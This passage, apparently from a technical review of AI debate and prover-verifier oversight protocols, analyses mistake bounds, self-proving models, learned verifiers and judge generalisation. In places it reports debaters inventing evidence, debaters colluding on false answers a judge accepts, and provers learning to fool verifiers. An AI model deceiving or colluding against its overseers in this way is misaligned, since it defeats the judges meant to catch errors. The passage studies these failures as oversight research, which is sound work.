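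If the judge ignored the arguments and always gave the true answer, this would be ordinary online learning, in which a learner predicts a label and then sees the correct one. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) restates the classical result that the fewest mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee in this setting equals the Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of questions in which every branch of answers fits some function in the class. For the contract it is 1, because a single wrong answer reveals the right one.

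### The debate learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues define a similar tree for debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. Each node contains the next question and the verdict on the previous debate, and has one outgoing edge for every combination of answer and transcript the debaters could produce. An adversary chooses the verdict at the end of each edge, but the verdicts along each path must be consistent with at least one judge in the class.

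The depth of a tree T is

depth(T) = min over paths q of ( max over true answers h that fit q of the number of rounds on q in which Alice's answer differs from h ).

On each path, the adversary picks the truth that makes Alice look worst, and the debaters pick the path where this does the least damage. The debate learning dimension is the depth of the deepest tree for the class.

The tree for the four-clause contract has a single round. Alice can give two answers and each debater can point to any of four clauses, so 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 edges leave the root. All of them end in the verdict "no". At least two clauses are unread after any of these debates, so either answer could be true. Alice's answer is a mistake if she said yes and no clause permits subletting, or if she said no and an unread clause permits it. Every path therefore has one possible mistake, and the tree has depth 1.

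The dimension of this class is 1, and adding rounds doesn't help the adversary. Alice can answer yes while the debaters point to clauses 1 and 2, and no while they point to clauses 3 and 4. After that, the debaters know the answer, and Alice has made at most one mistake.

With 4d clauses, the dimension is d. The debaters read at most two clauses per round, so after 2d − 1 verdicts of "no" both answers are still possible, and Alice has contradicted one of them at least d times. She can keep her mistakes to d by alternating between yes and no. For a contract of 400 clauses, that makes 100 mistakes, compared with one if she saw the true answer after each round. The dimension grows in proportion to the number of possible arguments, because a "no" reveals nothing about the remaining clauses. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arguments, it would be 2⁹⁹⁸.

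The main theorem is that the dimension equals the smallest number of mistakes that deterministic cooperating debaters can guarantee. The proof has two halves.

An adversary with a tree of depth d can force d mistakes by following it. Whatever the debaters do corresponds to an edge, and the adversary gives the verdict and next question found at the end of that edge. At the bottom of the tree, some possible truth that fits all the verdicts contradicts Alice at least d times, and the adversary declares it to be the real one. This argument requires the debaters' choices to be predictable.

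The debaters can also make at most d mistakes. Before every round, they calculate, for each action, the largest total of past and future mistakes that an adversary could still cause, and they choose the action with the smallest total. This total starts at no more than d and never rises, because it already allows for the worst future verdicts and questions. It is also never smaller than the number of mistakes Alice has already made, so she makes at most d.

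The Littlestone dimension doesn't include past mistakes, because in ordinary online learning everyone knows how many there were. Debaters may not know this number, so they have to keep a separate count for each possible truth. If Alice has answered "yes" five times and received five uninformative verdicts, she has made either no mistakes or five, depending on which possibility is true, and she should start saying "no".

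### Losing a debate and being wrong

Opposed debaters each try to win, and winning isn't the same as giving true answers. Lechner and colleagues connect the two through regret. They call a round irrefutable if Alice gave the true answer and chose arguments that no reply of Bob's could have overturned. A player who knew the judge would win every debate as Alice, so Alice's regret is the number of debates she loses. Nobody could win an irrefutable round as Bob, so his regret is the number of debates he loses minus the number of irrefutable rounds. Then

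mistakes ≤ Alice's regret + Bob's regret.

To prove this, let T be the number of rounds and U the number of irrefutable ones. Alice is right in every irrefutable round, so she makes at most T − U mistakes. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T equals Alice's losses plus Bob's. T − U is therefore Alice's losses plus (Bob's losses − U), which is the sum of their regrets.

Suppose Alice loses 12 debates out of 100 and Bob loses the other 88, of which 80 were irrefutable. Their regrets are 12 and 8, so at most 20 of Alice's answers were false. A developer can't calculate this bound from the verdicts, because whether a round was irrefutable depends on how the judge would have reacted to replies Bob never tried.

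Regret replaces a simpler standard, the number of debates a player loses in the worst case. That standard is useless for Bob because if Alice plays irrefutably in every round, he loses all T debates whatever he does. Every strategy therefore has the same worst case, and even always agreeing with Alice counts as optimal.

Lechner and colleagues show the damage with one question and two arguments for each side. Suppose the question is whether a tenant may sublet, and the true answer is yes. Alice can argue from the lease or from local custom, and Bob can only say "yes" or "no". If Alice cites the lease, the judge reads it and says yes, but if she cites custom, the judge repeats Bob's answer.

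| Alice cites | Bob says "no" | Bob says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| the lease | verdict yes | verdict yes |
| local custom | verdict no | verdict yes |

The debaters don't know the true answer or which of Alice's arguments gets the judge to look it up, so there are four possible judges. Alice can do no better in the worst case than to pick one of her four combinations of answer and argument at random, keep it as long as she wins, and switch to one she hasn't tried after each loss.

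Alice starts with "no, because of custom" a quarter of the time. If Bob always agrees with her, the judge then repeats his "no", so Alice wins, keeps her combination and is wrong in all T rounds. She therefore makes at least T/4 mistakes on average. The exact average is T/3 + 1/6, or about 100 mistakes in 300 debates, because she also sometimes starts with "no, because of the lease", loses once and then switches to custom.

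If Bob always contradicts her, Alice loses with every combination except "yes, because of the lease". She is equally likely to find it on her first, second, third or fourth attempt, so she loses 1.5 debates on average, however long the run. The paper's limit on her mistakes is also 1.5, but she actually makes only one on average, because one of the losing combinations, "yes, because of custom", gives the true answer and so doesn't count as a mistake.

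This example is weaker evidence against training on wins and losses than it looks. Within a single debate, Bob can't affect whether Alice's choice was irrefutable, so he keeps his regret low by winning whenever he can. Ordinary training also rewards him for winning, and a Bob who always agreed would learn that he wins more often by contradicting Alice. The example does rule out choosing Bob only for his worst case.

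### When opponents do worse than partners

Low regret isn't always possible, and without it the bound on mistakes guarantees little. Lechner and colleagues construct a class in which opposed debaters with the best possible worst-case regret make T/2 mistakes, while cooperating debaters make at most one.

The class contains one test question, which may come up any number of times, and an endless supply of other questions. On the test question, the judge gives the true answer whatever the debaters argue. The true answer to every other question is "no", and the debaters know this. But for each one, only one of Alice's two possible arguments works, and if she picks the other, Bob can get a verdict of "yes". When every question is new, she can't find out which argument works. Against a Bob who objects whenever he can, she loses half her debates even though all her answers are true.

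No Alice can therefore guarantee a regret below T/2. An Alice who answers the test question at random every time counts as optimal, because she loses only half her debates, even though she ignores verdicts from which she could have learned the answer. If every round asks the test question, half her answers are false. Cooperating debaters instead say no to all the other questions and copy the verdict on the test question after its first appearance.

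An opposed Alice could do the same. Her worst-case regret would still be T/2, which is optimal, and she would make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues write in their introduction that learning is impossible in such cases if the debaters act as adversaries, but they prove only that optimal worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning.

The example shows how rivalry can blur the training signal. Alice loses half the debates on new questions only because she can't guess which argument works. Training still pushes her toward the right answer, since she would lose every time if she said yes. But a developer would need more debates to tell winning half the time from never winning than to tell always winning from never winning.

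### Wrong verdicts

So far every verdict has come from one consistent judge. Lechner and colleagues also let up to k verdicts differ from what that judge would have said. Ordinary online learning copes well with such errors. By the result of Filmus and colleagues, a randomised learner for a class with Littlestone dimension d makes

k + Θ(√(kd) + d)

mistakes when the best function in the class disagrees with k of the labels, where Θ(·) means that the extra term has this size up to constant factors. Over a long run the extra term becomes small compared with the number of rounds, so the learner's error rate approaches the error rate of the labels. Learners with this property are called no-regret learners.

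Debaters can do much worse in another constructed class, where the true answer is the same for all questions and, for each question, one of the four combinations of arguments produces the wrong verdict. Cooperating debaters who choose their arguments at random see the right verdict three quarters of the time. If Alice answers with the majority of past verdicts, she makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the run. But if a random third of the rounds have a wrong verdict whatever the debaters argue, the right verdict appears in only 3/4 of the remaining 2/3, which is half of all rounds. The verdicts then contain no information about the true answer, and every strategy is wrong half the time. In 3,000 rounds, Alice makes 1,500 mistakes on average, although only 1,000 rounds have a verdict that is wrong whatever the debaters argue.

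The damage from wrong verdicts can also grow with the dimension. For every d, Lechner and colleagues give a class of dimension d in which k wrong verdicts force even randomised debaters to make on the order of kd mistakes. They state this result for debates of any length, but their proof covers only debates with one argument from each side.

The class is the contract with 4d clauses. Take 200 clauses, so that d is 50, and a judge who misreads the permitting clause as a prohibition the first 99 times the debaters point to it. To be sure of finding it, they have to point to every clause 100 times, which takes 10,000 rounds. If the contract is as likely to permit subletting as not, Alice's chance of being wrong starts at one half and can fall no faster than steadily to zero over those rounds. That makes about 2,500 mistakes, from wrong verdicts in fewer than 1 per cent of debates. (The printed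 proof arrives at about kd, or 4,950, because it treats both answers as equally likely even after a long series of "no" verdicts. Correcting this halves the constant but leaves the order of kd unchanged.)

An ordinary online learner who saw the answer each time, with 99 of the 10,000 labels wrong, would disagree with the labels 99 times plus a constant times 11. The number of false answers could be up to 99 higher, which is still far below 2,500. A wrong label affects only one round, but a wrong verdict can make the debaters work through every other argument before they retry the only one that matters.

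The 99 errors in the example all fall on the one clause that matters. If the judge instead misread clauses at random 1 per cent of the time, the debaters would usually find the right clause on the first attempt and could confirm it with a few repetitions. The theorem is therefore most relevant to blind spots, where people tend to misjudge the same kind of argument every time.

### Limiting the damage

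Lechner and colleagues also prove that 16kd mistakes are enough on average for any class of dimension d. Dividing the feedback protects their strategy.

1. The debaters run 4k copies of the optimal strategy for perfect verdicts.
2. In each round, Alice gives the answer that most copies propose.
3. The debaters pick one copy at random and use the arguments it suggests.
4. Only this copy sees the verdict.

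Each wrong verdict reaches only one copy, so at least 3k of the 4k copies never receive one. Each of these copies makes at most d mistakes when the debaters pick it, so together they make at most 4kd. When Alice is wrong, at least 2k copies proposed the false answer, and at least k of those never received a wrong verdict. The random choice picks one of these with probability at least 1/4, so Alice makes at most 4 × 4kd = 16kd mistakes.

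The debaters have to know k in advance to set the number of copies. With k = 10 and d = 5, they need 40 copies and the limit is 800 mistakes.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a related protocol in which the learner makes far fewer mistakes. The learner justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. If it calls an animal a zebra because it resembles an earlier zebra, the teacher may answer that it is a horse because it has no stripes. The learner restarts the optimal strategy whenever it has made more mistakes than would be possible with perfect feedback. This limits its total mistakes to (k + 1)d + k, or 65 for the same k and d. Debaters can't use this method because they never find out when they have made a mistake.

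Bar Oz and colleagues prove that no strategy does much better on every class, so sensitivity to faulty feedback isn't unique to debate. They also show that the harm from faulty feedback depends heavily on the class, and that some classes have no-regret learners. The same must be true of debate, because debate is ordinary online learning when the judge ignores the arguments.

Alice could answer by tossing a coin and be wrong in half the rounds, so the 16kd guarantee is only useful if it is below T/2. Even for d = 1, this requires fewer than one verdict in 32 to be wrong. Human judges are wrong far more often than that in hard cases. El Cronista's *Investigación de la UBA* reports on a University of Buenos Aires study in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of 100 scientific and technical claims over three rounds. People chose the true side 41.3 per cent of the time before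 reading the debates and 57.6 per cent afterwards, which still left them wrong about 42 per cent of the time.

Not all of those 42 count towards k. In the model, a reliable judge may give a wrong verdict if the debater on the true side argued badly, and the study doesn't separate these verdicts from errors of judgment. But the guarantee is useful only if at least nine tenths of the errors come from bad arguments.

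### What the debaters are assumed to know

The debaters need to know the verifier class. For the contract, this class is a list of 4d + 1 judges, but nobody can list all the ways a person might react to arguments in English. A broad class is more likely to contain the real judge, but it usually has a higher dimension. If the real judge isn't in the class, every verdict that differs from that of the closest judge in the class counts towards k. Even when the class is known, the optimal strategy requires searching through all possible debate trees before each round, and Lechner and colleagues don't offer a faster method.

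The list of arguments has to be finite. Texts below a given length form a finite list, but the contract example shows that the dimension can grow in proportion to the number of texts. A class that captured the similarities between real arguments might have a low dimension, but the paper doesn't give such a class for anything like a human judge.

The dimension also applies only to debaters who never choose at random. In the class where one combination in four gives the wrong verdict, the adversary can predict which arguments deterministic debaters will use on a new question and return whichever verdict is least helpful. The dimension of this class is infinite, yet debaters who choose at random make fewer than nine mistakes. In ordinary online learning, randomness reduces mistakes by at most half. Language models normally sample their words at random, so the dimension may greatly overstate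 how hard a class is for them.

A finite mistake bound is also a strict standard. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) studies another setting in which learners never find out whether a prediction was correct. In that setting, a class can be learnable even if its dimension is infinite, as long as the dimension for runs of T rounds grows slowly enough with T. The same may be true of debate, where a developer would be happy if mistakes grew only as the square root of T.

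The theorem counts mistakes rather than judgments, which is the more important limitation when estimating how many judgments training needs. Every round uses one verdict, even if the debaters learn nothing from it, while a wrong answer during training does little harm if the trained model is right. In the 400-clause contract, 200 verdicts settle the question, and Alice makes 100 mistakes along the way only because the protocol forces her to answer before she knows.

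If the questions are drawn at random from a fixed source, a standard argument converts the limit on mistakes into a number of judgments. If Alice makes at most d mistakes in T rounds, a version of her picked at random from those rounds answers a new question falsely with an average probability of at most d/T. With d = 5, 500 judgments bring this limit down to 1 per cent. This is far below the 1.1 million debates needed to learn the four-message game from verdicts alone, but the saving comes from knowing a class with such a low dimension. The theorem itself covers the worst possible sequence of questions, so a developer who can choose the questions might need even fewer judgments.

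The paper reports no experiments, and its examples are small tables built to distinguish between definitions. They prove that a problem can occur but not that it is common. The paper seems to have no published replies yet.

### What rivalry was for

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters may be a promising and neglected approach. When Bob cooperates, he raises counter-arguments in good faith, "for the sake of the argument", so that the judge reaches the right conclusion. The theory assumes that he behaves this way. Both debaters aim to minimise the number of mistakes, but nobody can reward them for that, because the protocol never reveals the true answers.

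A developer would have to reward something they can observe. If both debaters earned a point whenever the verdict matched Alice's answer, they would do best by agreeing on any answer the judge will accept. In the tenant example, Bob would repeat whatever Alice says, leaving her wrong in about a third of all rounds while both debaters earn nearly the maximum reward. If Bob instead earns points by refuting Alice, this agreement ends within a few rounds.

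The zero-sum game of Irving and colleagues doesn't rely on the debaters' good faith, whereas cooperation requires debaters who already want to give true answers, which is what the training is supposed to produce. Some experimental evidence also supports rivalry. In the tests on code, logic and mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adding a critic made judges accept fewer wrong answers without changing how often they rejected right ones.

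Other experiments favour cooperation, at least for models not trained to debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of language models look for errors in other models' answers. When told to win, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than their better model did alone, on a scale that gives most weight to finding every error. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. When asked instead to add missing evidence and concede good points, the pairs scored higher on average than the better model alone.

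Their theory has the same gap as that of Lechner and colleagues, because it defines collaborating debaters as ones who try to give the judge information about the true answer. Models may well do this when prompted, since their earlier training made them fairly cooperative, but training them on a reward for agreement could change that. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) does train two models to collaborate, a conversation model and one that gives it feedback, using rewards that both can increase. It aims to make responses safer without causing too many refusals of harmless requests. This leaves open whether such rewards would keep two debaters honest when the judge can't check the answer. A developer could test this on problems with known answers by hiding the answers from the judge and counting how often the pair agrees on a false one.

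## Training a prover to convince a verifier

If a program can check the argument for an answer, training needs no human judgments. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies "self-proving" models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed verifier, a program that people have already proved reliable. The verifier may question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects, but there is no opposing debater.

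### What the verifier guarantees

The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. As a proof, the model gives two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, for which 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The verifier accepts if the sum is correct and 53 divides both 212 and 159. A wrong answer can't pass both checks, because the greatest common divisor always divides the sum, so the sum can't be smaller than it, and a number that divides both can't be larger.

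A verifier needs two properties. Completeness means that some honest prover can convince it of the right answer to every question. Soundness means that it accepts a false answer with probability at most s, whatever the question and however the prover argues. For the greatest common divisor, s is zero.

Neither property depends on the trained model. The model has a separate success rate, which Amit and colleagues call its verifiability:

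ver(θ) = P[the verifier accepts the answer and proof from the model with parameters θ],

where the question comes at random from a fixed source. A model with a success rate of 90 per cent and a verifier with s = 1 per cent must give the right answer to at least 89 per cent of questions.

The success rate is an average over questions, so the model may fail every time on a particular question. Soundness holds for each question separately, even if someone trained the model to deceive. If the verifier accepts an answer, the user can rely on it without knowing how the model was trained. In debate, this protection depends on Bob being competent.

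### Imitating accepted proofs

Transcript Learning trains the model to copy proofs that the verifier has accepted. The developer collects these honest transcripts and adjusts the model to make their tokens (words or symbols) more likely. Let α₁, …, α_C be the probabilities that the model assigns to the C tokens of an honest transcript, each given everything before it. Their product is the probability that the model reproduces the whole transcript. The agreement A(θ) is the average of this product over questions and transcripts. It is never higher than the success rate, because the verifier accepts every copy of an accepted transcript.

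The gradient of A is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises A fastest. Amit and colleagues prove that

∇A(θ) = E[ α₁α₂…α_C × (∇log α₁ + … + ∇log α_C) ],

where E is the average over questions and honest transcripts. The proof uses two facts: the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each transcript therefore gives an estimate of the right direction that is correct on average.

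The convergence theorem says that after

N ≥ 4 × C² × B_Norm² × B_Lip² / ε²

transcripts, the expected success rate is at least 1 − ε. An answer and proof in their experiment take up to 12 tokens, including signs and separators. With C = 12, ε = 0.1 and invented values of 10 for B_Norm and 1 for B_Lip, the model needs 5.76 million transcripts. Halving ε or doubling the length of the proof quadruples this number.

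The theorem depends on four assumptions.

- The agreement is concave in the parameters, or equivalently the error 1 − A is convex, so training can't get stuck on a minor peak.
- The model's log-probabilities are Lipschitz continuous, which means that moving the parameters by a distance r changes each of them by at most B_Lip × r.
- Some parameters within a distance B_Norm of zero have an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
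- The developer can obtain honest transcripts for questions from the same source that the model will face later.

Concavity fails for neural networks, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge. If it has to hold for all parameters, it fails for every model that can learn anything, because a concave function that stays between 0 and 1 everywhere is constant. The theorem makes sense if the agreement is concave within the distance B_Norm and training never leaves that region. Even there, a concave function can't be almost flat when it is far below its maximum. But a model that picks among 210 tokens at random reproduces a 12-token transcript with a probability below 1 in 10²⁷, and the lemma multiplies the first update by this probability, so the agreement is almost flat there. Ordinary training on examples raises the log-probability instead. Its gradient is the lemma's sum without the multiplication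 by this probability, so it doesn't vanish in this way.

A network with several layers also has no Lipschitz bound over all possible parameters, since the weights in one layer multiply the effect of those in another. It has a bound, B_Lip, within a bounded region of parameters, but this may be very large.

In support of the third assumption, Amit and colleagues cite proofs that transformers, the networks behind language models, can carry out any computation, but these don't show that a network of a given size can do it. The assumption also requires the model to reproduce the particular proofs in the transcripts, not just to prove its answers. For 212 and 159, the numbers 4 and −5 are as good a proof as 1 and −1. If the honest prover chose between these two by tossing a coin, no model could agree with it more than half the time. The developer therefore needs a prover that nearly always gives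 the same proof, as Euclid's algorithm does.

Honest transcripts are easy to collect if a fast algorithm already solves the problem and proves the answer, but then the model is less needed. Amit and colleagues also suggest starting from the solution and building the problem from it. For example, a developer may want large primes p along with the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find afterwards. The developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. The model may then learn patterns that come from how the training questions were built instead of general reasoning. For a question about whether a lease is fair, somebody would have to write the honest arguments.

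### Learning from the verifier's decisions

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) doesn't need honest transcripts. The model writes its own answer and proof, the verifier checks them, and the parameters change only if it accepts. The gradient lemma for this method is

∇ver(θ) = E[ Acc × (∇log p₁ + … + ∇log p_C) ],

where Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects, and p₁, …, p_C are the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The average is now over the model's own attempts. RLVF thus raises the success rate itself, whereas Transcript Learning raises a lower limit on it. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts learns nothing from the other 9,999, so Amit and colleagues start RLVF from a model that has already learned from transcripts.

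RLVF is a policy-gradient method, and Amit and colleagues leave its convergence to future work because proving convergence for such methods is difficult. Their proof for Transcript Learning would carry over if the success rate were concave in the parameters, since the RLVF update is also correct on average and obeys the same size limit. They don't make this assumption, which would be as unrealistic for neural networks as the one in the Transcript Learning proof. Having the only convergence bound is therefore weak evidence that Transcript Learning works better in practice.

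By their account, developers have widely adopted a version of RLVF under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". This version adds a term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They tested each model on 1,000 unseen pairs.

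| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model answers almost every question correctly but can't prove many of its answers. An accepted proof establishes that the answer is correct. The verifier rejects 39.7 per cent of the model's answers, but about 97 per cent of those are correct, so a rejection is only weak evidence of a mistake.

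RLVF improved the success rate slowly. The single run took four million iterations and 34 days on one graphics processor, while runs of Transcript Learning with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the starting rate as 40, 48 and 60.3 per cent in different places, and the final rate as 78.3 or 79.3 per cent. At the stated 2,048 attempts per iteration, the verifier made about 8.2 billion checks. Human judges taking two minutes per check would have needed more than 270 million hours.

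The best method showed the model the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before each proof. At test time, the model also writes such steps, but the verifier sees only the proof. Three steps add nine numbers to the three the model already has to write. The convergence bound grows with the square of the length, so it implies that training would need far more transcripts. In the experiment, the success rate rose from 60.3 to 96 per cent with the same number of iterations. The models also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than their training examples showed, so they had learned more than how to carry out those steps. The bound doesn't account for how much easier a proof is to learn when the examples show how to derive it.

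### A verifier that has to learn

For many tasks, nobody can write a program that checks the answer. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains the verifier along with the prover. The verifier gets a yes/no question and one message from the prover, and is trained to answer correctly. The prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes", whether or not that is correct, so their goals conflict only when the right answer is no.

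In one example, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier looks there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejects it.

Whether an equilibrium of this game is sound depends on the order in which the prover and verifier fix their strategies (their network weights) and on when they learn the question. Anil and colleagues consider all eight orders.

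| Order of choices | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | yes | nothing |
| Both at once, then question | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | no | the prover reveals nothing |
| Any of the four orders in which the verifier chooses after the question | no | the verifier picks "always yes" or "always no" to suit the question |

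Suppose the verifier chooses first and commits to accepting only if it finds a plus at the stated coordinates. The prover then does best to send the right coordinates when there is a plus, and it can't win when there isn't one. A verifier that anticipates the prover's best reply has no reason to choose a rule that the prover can fool. This argument assumes that the verifier can learn a perfect rule.

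A prover that chooses its strategy before the verifier does has an incentive to hide the truth. Each side's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier assigns to that side's target answer. If half the images contain a plus and the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than assign 50 per cent to each answer, so the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every image. Messages that reveal the truth reduce this loss to zero on the half where the prover's target answer is correct, but make it infinite on the half where it is wrong.

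If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a prover that sends noise and a verifier that ignores the messages are in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. A useful protocol is also an equilibrium, but reaching an equilibrium doesn't show that training has found a useful protocol.

In experiments on two algorithmic tasks, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifiers and optimised messages directly to fool them. The protocols still worked, but verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, which is another reason to be cautious about training cooperating debaters. As with the test of a frozen debater, a failed search doesn't prove that no deceptive message exists.

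### Training for the worst case

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that the 2021 result requires a verifier that never accepts a false answer. With one message from the prover, this limits the method to problems in NP. The paper also argues that if the verifier can randomise, an equilibrium no longer guarantees a useful protocol. The printed counterexample seems to contain an error in the prover's best reply, but the conclusion holds in other small games. The guarantee fails because the loss is an average. If one rule handles all the common questions correctly and gets a rare kind backwards, a verifier that minimises its average loss will use that rule almost all the time.

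Their protocol lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds and replaces the average with the worst case. Let W₁ be the highest probability of a wrong decision on any question whose answer is yes, and W₀ the highest on any question whose answer is no. Then

verifier's loss = W₁ + W₀,

prover's loss = W₁ − W₀.

The prover therefore tries to convince the verifier in every true case and to fool it in at least one false case. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier chooses first. "Valid" is a low standard here. It only means that the two error limits add up to less than one, so a verifier that rejects true claims 40 per cent of the time and accepts false ones 50 per cent of the time would pass. Repeating the exchange can reduce these errors, but the theorem doesn't give the number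 of labels or games needed to find even this weak protocol.

A developer can approximate an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses first by letting the prover learn faster than the verifier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise the reverse for prover-estimator debate, where the prover chooses first.

The worst case over all questions is hard to train for, because nobody can see every question. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error on enough labelled examples is sufficient. Alternatively, an adversary can search for the questions the verifier does worst on. But the adversary must pick one question whose true answer is yes and one whose true answer is no, so it needs to know the labels of the questions it finds.

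### Graphs and buggy programs

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs are the same apart from the order of their nodes. Hammond and Adam-Day gave it a smaller network than the prover's and chose graphs that it couldn't fully classify alone. When it could question the prover over several rounds, it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. It can pick a random node in one graph and check whether the prover finds a similar node in the other. The one-message game doesn't allow this, because the verifier can't ask anything. Debate didn't improve accuracy either, which Hammond and Adam-Day attribute to the difficulty of learning the same procedure with two provers.

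The second experiment is closer to real use. GPT-4o argued about whether a Python program solved a given problem, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had to decide. The data covered 4,877 problems, each with a correct solution and a copy into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, with a median change of seven characters. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned the models on the exchanges in which the models had earned a reward.

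Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. The protocols in which one or two provers answer the verifier's questions improved accuracy most, by about 11 per cent. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. The protocol with two provers that share the same goal had the fewest such cases.

Debate did less well at first because the verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the debater arguing against a program has the easier task because it only has to point to one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. Training made the imbalance worse because it used only the exchanges in which the verifier had guessed correctly. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verifier's guess with the true label in 80 per cent of the training exchanges, and reduced this share to zero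 over the run. This lowered the number of cases that the verifier always got wrong under every protocol, and debate did particularly well. It also greatly improved the verifier trained alone, so some of the earlier advantage of interaction probably came from a badly trained baseline.

These results don't test the worst-case theory directly. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use the more advanced training methods they describe, and the ten repetitions measure only how often the verifier fails consistently on the test cases, not how it would do on the hardest possible program.

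### The price of a learned verifier

In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, RLVF used billions of decisions without anyone giving the model a true answer. The program could make them because people had already worked out what counts as a proof. A learned verifier has to learn this from examples. Its loss compares its decision with the true answer, so someone has to supply that answer for every training question.

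Labeling the programs took almost no effort, because the dataset included human solutions and automatic tests. At two minutes per program, labeling all 9,754 by hand would have taken 325 hours. On the graph problem, accuracy rose sharply once the dataset reached 10,000 pairs.

The amount of labelling needed grows with the number of different questions, not the number of games. The prover and verifier can argue about the same labelled program many times, whereas a human judge in debate training has to give a new verdict on every new transcript. Labelling may therefore take less human effort when people can find the right answer with enough time.

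Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer reliably, so the labels for those questions are doubtful. Where the labels are wrong, the prover and verifier learn to agree on mistakes. The worst-case objective is especially vulnerable, because one false label in 10,000 can determine the maximum that the verifier is trained to reduce. A developer could instead train the verifier on easier questions with known answers and hope that its rule still works on harder ones.

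## From judged debates to unseen questions

A judge that agrees with every label in its training set may still misjudge the next debate. If that debate comes from the same source as the labelled ones, a short calculation shows how many labels are enough to make this unlikely. Debate training breaks this condition because the debaters learn from the verdicts and then argue differently.

### How many labels a judge needs

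Suppose a developer has a list H of candidate judges, one of which gives the right verdict on every debate. People label m debates from a fixed source, and the developer picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on at least a share ε of all debates from that source. A bad candidate agrees with one random label with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

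m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the developer needs (13.8 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,700 labels. This figure and those for debaters below are worked examples, not published results. With a trillion candidates, the developer would need only about 3,100 labels. If no candidate fits every label, the developer has to estimate error rates instead. Estimating the rates of a million candidates to within one percentage point takes about 88,000 labels.

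Real judges come from a much larger set than a list of a million. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the formula requires more than a trillion labels. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) avoid this in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* by counting only what training adds to an existing model. They start from guardrail models, which classify another model's outputs as safe or unsafe, and freeze all the original weights. In their smallest example, training adds one two-bit number for each of 32 layers and one 16-bit scale that all layers share, or 80 bits in total. By their formula, if this judge makes no errors on about 7,100 labelled examples, its error rate on new ones is at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

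The formula also covers judges that make some errors on the sample. Across five guardrail models and four benchmarks, Lamb and colleagues found that the strength of the guarantee depended more on the size of the addition than on the size of the original model. This is encouraging for large judges only if a small addition is enough to teach the task. The guardrail models classify single responses, and judging debates may require a larger addition.

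### How many questions debaters need

For debaters, the equivalent problem is whether an equilibrium on the training questions is still close to one on new questions. Let Alice and Bob each have a million strategies, where a strategy is a complete way of debating any question. W(a, b) is the share of all questions on which Alice's strategy a beats Bob's strategy b, and Ŵ(a, b) is the same share on the training questions. Suppose the two shares differ by at most η for every pair of strategies, and that a and b form an equilibrium on the training questions. Then for any other strategy a′ of Alice's,

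W(a′, b) ≤ Ŵ(a′, b) + η ≤ Ŵ(a, b) + η ≤ W(a, b) + 2η.

The middle step holds because Alice can't gain on the training questions by switching strategies. She can therefore gain at most 2η on all questions, and the same holds for Bob. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) uses a result of this kind for games whose payoffs must be estimated from noisy samples.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the win rate of one pair on m random questions is off by more than η with probability at most 2e^(−2mη²). There are 10¹² pairs, so all the estimates are good enough with probability 1 − δ if

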